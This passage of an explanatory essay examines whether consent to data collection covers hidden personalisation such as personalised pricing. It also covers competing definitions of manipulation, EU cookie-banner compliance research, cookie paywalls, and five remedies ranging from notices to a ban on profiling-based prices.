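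Even the furniture shop may not have known in March how it would use her data in June. Between 36% and 49% of the European Commission's respondents, depending on the type of personalisation, worried that companies might use their data for a new purpose or share it with unknown parties. These people evidently don't regard permission to collect data as permission for every later use.

Many differences are too small to matter, including most of the price differences that the Commission's mystery shoppers found. But a single click to consent covers every later use of personalisation, including the rare ones that make a large difference. If 99 personalised prices in 100 differ by a few cents and one adds €60 to a hotel bill, a customer could reasonably want the company to ask her only about the hotel. That is a reason to ask her less often, but it doesn't mean she has agreed to pay the extra €60.

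Most disclosure experiments found little effect on purchases, so it is harder to show that knowing about a difference would change what people do. However, a patient who would have agreed to an operation anyway was still entitled to hear about its main risk. People also seem to think the information is relevant, since 28% of the Commission's respondents were concerned that personalised pricing would make them pay more.

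Some people would rather not know what has been tailored to them, and they can consent to not being told. Participants in a drug trial agree not to find out whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, but they know that there are two groups, what the drug might do and that they can leave. A shop could similarly get customers' informed consent to personal prices that it doesn't mark individually, if it told them how much prices could vary and let them withdraw.

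Agreeing to data collection can count as informed consent to hidden tailoring that a person expects or doesn't care about, but not to tailoring that she wouldn't expect and would want to know about. Personalised pricing is the clearest example of the second kind, because fewer people know about it than about other kinds of tailoring and it can cost them money.

### Open manipulation and harmless concealment

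A customer who had agreed to everything might still object that a company was manipulating her. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion because it is hidden. A persuader gives the target reasons to weigh, and a coercer leaves the target no acceptable alternative, but in both cases the target usually knows what is happening. A manipulator covertly exploits a weakness, so the target may pursue goals she hasn't chosen or act for reasons she wouldn't recognise as her own.

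On this view, manipulation harms people even when it benefits them. A person secretly steered into eating better becomes healthier but no longer understands her own behaviour.

Targeted adverts need not be manipulative in this sense. Susser and colleagues think a doctor's contact details on a health website are unlikely to influence anyone covertly. But they would condemn a psychiatrist who aimed adverts at people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when those people were thought to feel worst. They also cite an Australian newspaper's 2017 report that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this information to target adverts at teenagers.

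The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he describes Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more adverts for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk thinks the adverts still manipulate her.

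A betting company could go further and disclose everything by offering a man a free £20 bet with the label "You are seeing this because you lost money this week". He would know who was targeting him and why, but the company would still be exploiting his urge to win the money back. Susser and colleagues could criticise the advert as exploitative, but it wouldn't meet their definition of manipulation.

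Klenk also objects that their definition makes manipulation depend on the target's reaction. If the betting advert had no label, it would manipulate a man who didn't know why he was seeing it, but not a former employee who recognised the technique, even though the company treated both the same way. Klenk worries that this could make victims partly responsible for seeing through the trick, and encourage governments to educate the public instead of restricting companies.

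Susser and colleagues' distinction between attempted and successful manipulation gives a partial answer. The company tried to manipulate both men and can be blamed for both attempts. But the distinction doesn't help with the labelled advert, because there the company isn't trying to hide anything.

Influence can also be hidden without being manipulative. An online bookshop might read the language setting of a customer's browser and list French editions first for French speakers, without mentioning it. Many customers would never notice, but the shop is helping them find books they can read. Klenk gives the example of a nurse who assists in an operation and affects the patient without the patient noticing. Susser and colleagues wouldn't call either case manipulation, because nobody exploits a weakness.

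Klenk proposes a different test, under which a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and doesn't care whether the chosen method shows that person any reasons for it. Klenk first called this "careless influence", but writes in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "careless" wrongly suggested lazy people rather than careful schemers. The betting company meets the test if it chose the offer simply because such offers bring losing customers back.

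The test covers a lot of ordinary behaviour, such as parents getting young children to do things without explaining why. A shop that ranked products only by what sold best might also meet the test, even if it explained the ranking in full. Klenk accepts that manipulation in this sense is often permissible, so lawmakers would need another reason to ban a practice, such as the harm it causes.

It is also unclear how much manipulation reduces people's control over their own lives. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that researchers need to test whether manipulative technology causes a loss of autonomy. The experiments on hidden personalisation mostly measured purchases, opinions and awareness, so they don't show whether it reduces autonomy.

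The implications for consent are the same under either definition. A company can make an influence open by disclosing it, but the influence may still exploit a weakness. The bookshop, by contrast, hardly needs to ask French speakers for consent before showing them French books.

### What happens when people refuse

Cookie banners show how consent works when companies ask for it billions of times. In the Commission's mystery shopping for the 2018 study, shoppers could refuse cookies in only 22% of visits. That was before the GDPR applied, and refusing has become easier since.

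*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used archived web pages to examine 11,364 sites in 30 European countries. Among sites that had a banner throughout the period, the share with a button to reject all cookies rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. Its tool detected only about half of the banners found by hand, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. The 2.94% is lower than the Commission's 22% partly because the two studies looked at different sites. The Commission's mystery shoppers may also have counted refusals through a settings menu.

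Regulators seem to have driven some of the improvement. In December 2021, the French data protection authority penalised Google and Meta for not putting a "reject" button on the same screen as "accept", and Google then changed its banner throughout the EU. Dimova and colleagues also found more compliant banners where regulators had been more active. But the firms that supply ready-made banners contributed little. Among pages using banners from two popular suppliers, 55% of those with Cookiebot's banner had a reject button, compared with 13% of those with Cookies Consent's. A visitor's chance of refusing easily can therefore depend on which supplier the website uses.

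A website can include a reject button in its cookie banner and still steer people away from it. Grossman, Smith and colleagues visited 2,579 websites in December 2024 and used a computer vision model to estimate which parts of each banner attracted the eye (*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*, 2025). They judged the banners on 45% of the relevant sites fully compliant with the GDPR and regulators' advice, but 38% of those compliant banners drew attention to the accept button. If both figures cover the same sites, only about 28% had a compliant banner that did not draw attention to accepting.

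The effect of this on people's choices is less certain. Grossman and colleagues note that experiments on banner design often have few participants, many of whom click "accept" out of habit. They add that people may share data more readily when they trust the researchers to protect it.

*Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a 2024 Bitkom Research survey of about 1,000 internet users in which 24% said they accepted all cookies, 21% said they rejected all of them and 33% said they customised their choices. These answers are self-reported, and some people may have described what they thought they ought to do. Since 76% found cookie banners annoying, some of those who accept all cookies may just want the banner to go away.

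Refusing cookies doesn't always stop a website from placing them. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) cites an earlier study of 97,000 EU websites, which found that 65.4% of those with a reject option still placed analytics or advertising cookies after a visitor had refused. Some of these cookies may only have counted visits, so the figure doesn't measure how many sites kept personalising. But a visitor who clicks "reject" and concludes that nobody is tracking her would often be wrong. Refusing cookies also doesn't stop a shop from using the purchases recorded in her account.

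Part of the problem is technical. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, explains that when visitors opt out, sites commonly still send their data to advertising companies, along with a marker showing the opt-out. The sites then rely on those companies to discard the data, and visitors cannot check whether they do.

*When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) reports that 58% of the EU sites it examined had a way to withdraw consent, but that withdrawing was often harder than agreeing. This matters because a customer may learn how a company uses her data only months after she accepted. A furniture buyer who consented in March, for example, could discover in June that her data had raised the price of a desk, and then struggle to find the consent setting.

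### Paying to avoid tracking

Some websites let visitors in only if they accept tracking or pay a fee. *To Be or Not to Be (in the EU)* (2024) calls this a cookie paywall. Meta introduced a similar choice on Facebook and Instagram, and in 2024 the European Commission charged the company with breaching the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms.

*I will never pay for this* (2025) reports focus groups in which several participants said they would never pay to avoid tracking. They resented the paywalls and expected to be able to refuse tracking without losing anything. The researchers argue that people who accept tracking because they can't afford the fee may be under economic pressure, which would undermine their consent. Richer users can pay the fee instead. Focus groups can't show how common these views are, and people often buy things they said they would never pay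 for.

Charging for a service is not coercive in itself, since newspapers have always done it. A reader who wants neither to pay nor to be tracked can go to another news site, so she is under little pressure. Someone whose friends all use one social network has much less choice. A fee of €3 a month may seem reasonable for one website, but avoiding tracking on 20 such sites would cost €60 a month.

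A paywall also does little to inform the choice. The visitor learns what it costs to avoid tracking but not what tracking would change. If accepting tracking would add €5 a month to the prices she sees elsewhere, paying the €3 fee would save her money, but she can't know this when she chooses.

### Five remedies

Better banners would help people control what data companies collect, but most of the remaining problems arise when companies use it. Five remedies address different parts of the problem.

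| Remedy | Mistaken belief it can correct | Harm that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that something is personalised | That personal data played no part | People may not see it, or may take it as a sign of a discount |
| An explanation of the basis and data | That the price reflects only costs or demand, or that a particular kind of data is irrelevant | People may not learn what others see, or be able to avoid a higher price |
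| A view of what others or a default user see | The uniformity belief, and the belief that a tailored selection is typical | People without an alternative still have to accept what they get |
| An off switch | None directly, though users can compare results with it on and off | People who don't use it remain exposed, and those who do may lose discounts |
| A ban on certain uses | None, though it makes the uniformity belief true more often | Permitted tailoring and random tests can still produce hidden differences |

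A hotel that normally charges £110 might quote £130 to a woman whose data suggest she is travelling to a funeral. If a notice says only that her price is personalised, she might assume she is getting a discount. Susser and colleagues doubt that standard notices can protect people from manipulation. To resist it, people would have to know who is influencing them, by what strategy and why. The transparency paradox is that a notice short enough to read will leave some of this out, while a complete one will overwhelm the reader.

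An explanation would help her more. If the hotel said it had raised the price because her recent purchases suggested a bereavement, she would know that the increase had nothing to do with demand. She could also object if the hotel had mistaken a birthday bouquet for funeral flowers. But the explanation might not mention the £110, and she would still need a room near the funeral.

The most direct correction would be to show her the £110. She would then see that other people were getting a different price and how much her data was costing her. The equivalent on a feed would be a count of all the comments on each side, so that a supporter of the bypass could see that opponents had posted more. A hotel that personalised every price would have no standard price to show her, but it could show an average, or the price for a new visitor with no history. An average would also protect other guests'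 privacy.

The comparison is less reliable for chatbots, because an answer with the user's stored data and one without it might differ by chance.

If the woman could turn personalisation off, and the hotel then really did ignore her data, she could get the £110 price herself. WIK-Consult's *Review of EU consumer law in relation to online personalised advertising* draws on interviews, published research and checks of websites. The consultancy found that compliance with the rules on consent and transparency had been patchy, and that companies had applied them in ways that did not let consumers make truly informed choices about personalised adverts. It therefore recommends a clear option without personalisation, especially as AI may make informed consent harder.

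People can use such an option without understanding how the personalisation works. A customer who doesn't know which of her purchases affect her prices can still decide that she would rather none of them did. WIK-Consult also warns that further transparency could overload people with information, which a simple switch would largely avoid.

But a switch for turning personalisation off protects only those who use it. If a shop raises prices for ten customers in every 100 and one customer in five uses the switch, it will protect about two of the ten. It could protect fewer, because shops may charge more to customers who rarely compare prices, and those customers may also be less likely to change their settings. Having personalisation off by default would protect all ten, except any who turned it on.

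This is why critics such as Domínguez de Olazábal think the proposed Digital Fairness Act leaves too much to users. She adds that companies shouldn't be able to defend manipulation by pointing to an off switch. In *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, Ströbele Romero (2026) warns that one proposed rule could become the new cookie banner and notes that some of the restrictions would apply only to minors.

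The proposal would also remove some obstacles to refusing. Domínguez de Olazábal welcomes its ban on ten deceptive designs, including deliberately complicated ways to refuse and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. BEUC, in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, supports the Act and expects it to give consumers back control over the time and money they spend online. The Act would make refusing easier for people who want to refuse, but it would do little for those who never think about it.

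A single setting that applied to every site would reduce the work of refusing tracking. *Getting Digital Fairness Right* (2026), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urges the EU to recognise automatic signals from browsers and phones that reject tracking on the user's behalf. It also urges the EU to treat banners that override these signals as unfair, and to ban schemes that make people pay for privacy. Someone who visits 30 new sites a week and spends eight seconds refusing cookies on each will spend about three and a half hours a year doing so, but she could set the signal once. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* notes that such signals are not yet in wide use.

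A ban would protect the hotel guest even if she never opened a settings page. BEUC's *Each consumer a separate market?* (2023) proposes a general ban on using personal data to set prices by predicting an individual's behaviour, such as how much they would pay or how likely they are to switch to a competitor. The ban would still allow discounts that don't rely on profiling, and fully transparent pricing that uses only the data a service needs, such as insurers' risk assessments. Companies would have to prove that they were complying, which would matter because outsiders can rarely see why two prices differ.

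BEUC's ban would hurt people who benefit from personalised pricing. In the earlier example of an item that one buyer valued at £16 and another at £8, the seller would go back to charging everyone £16, and the second buyer would go without. WIK-Consult doesn't regard personalised prices as a problem in themselves, but suggests that lawmakers consider banning particular practices and tightening the conditions for profiling, especially of children. A ban on particular practices could cover the funeral surcharge and allow the £8 offer, though the customer who paid £16 might still not know that the offer existed.
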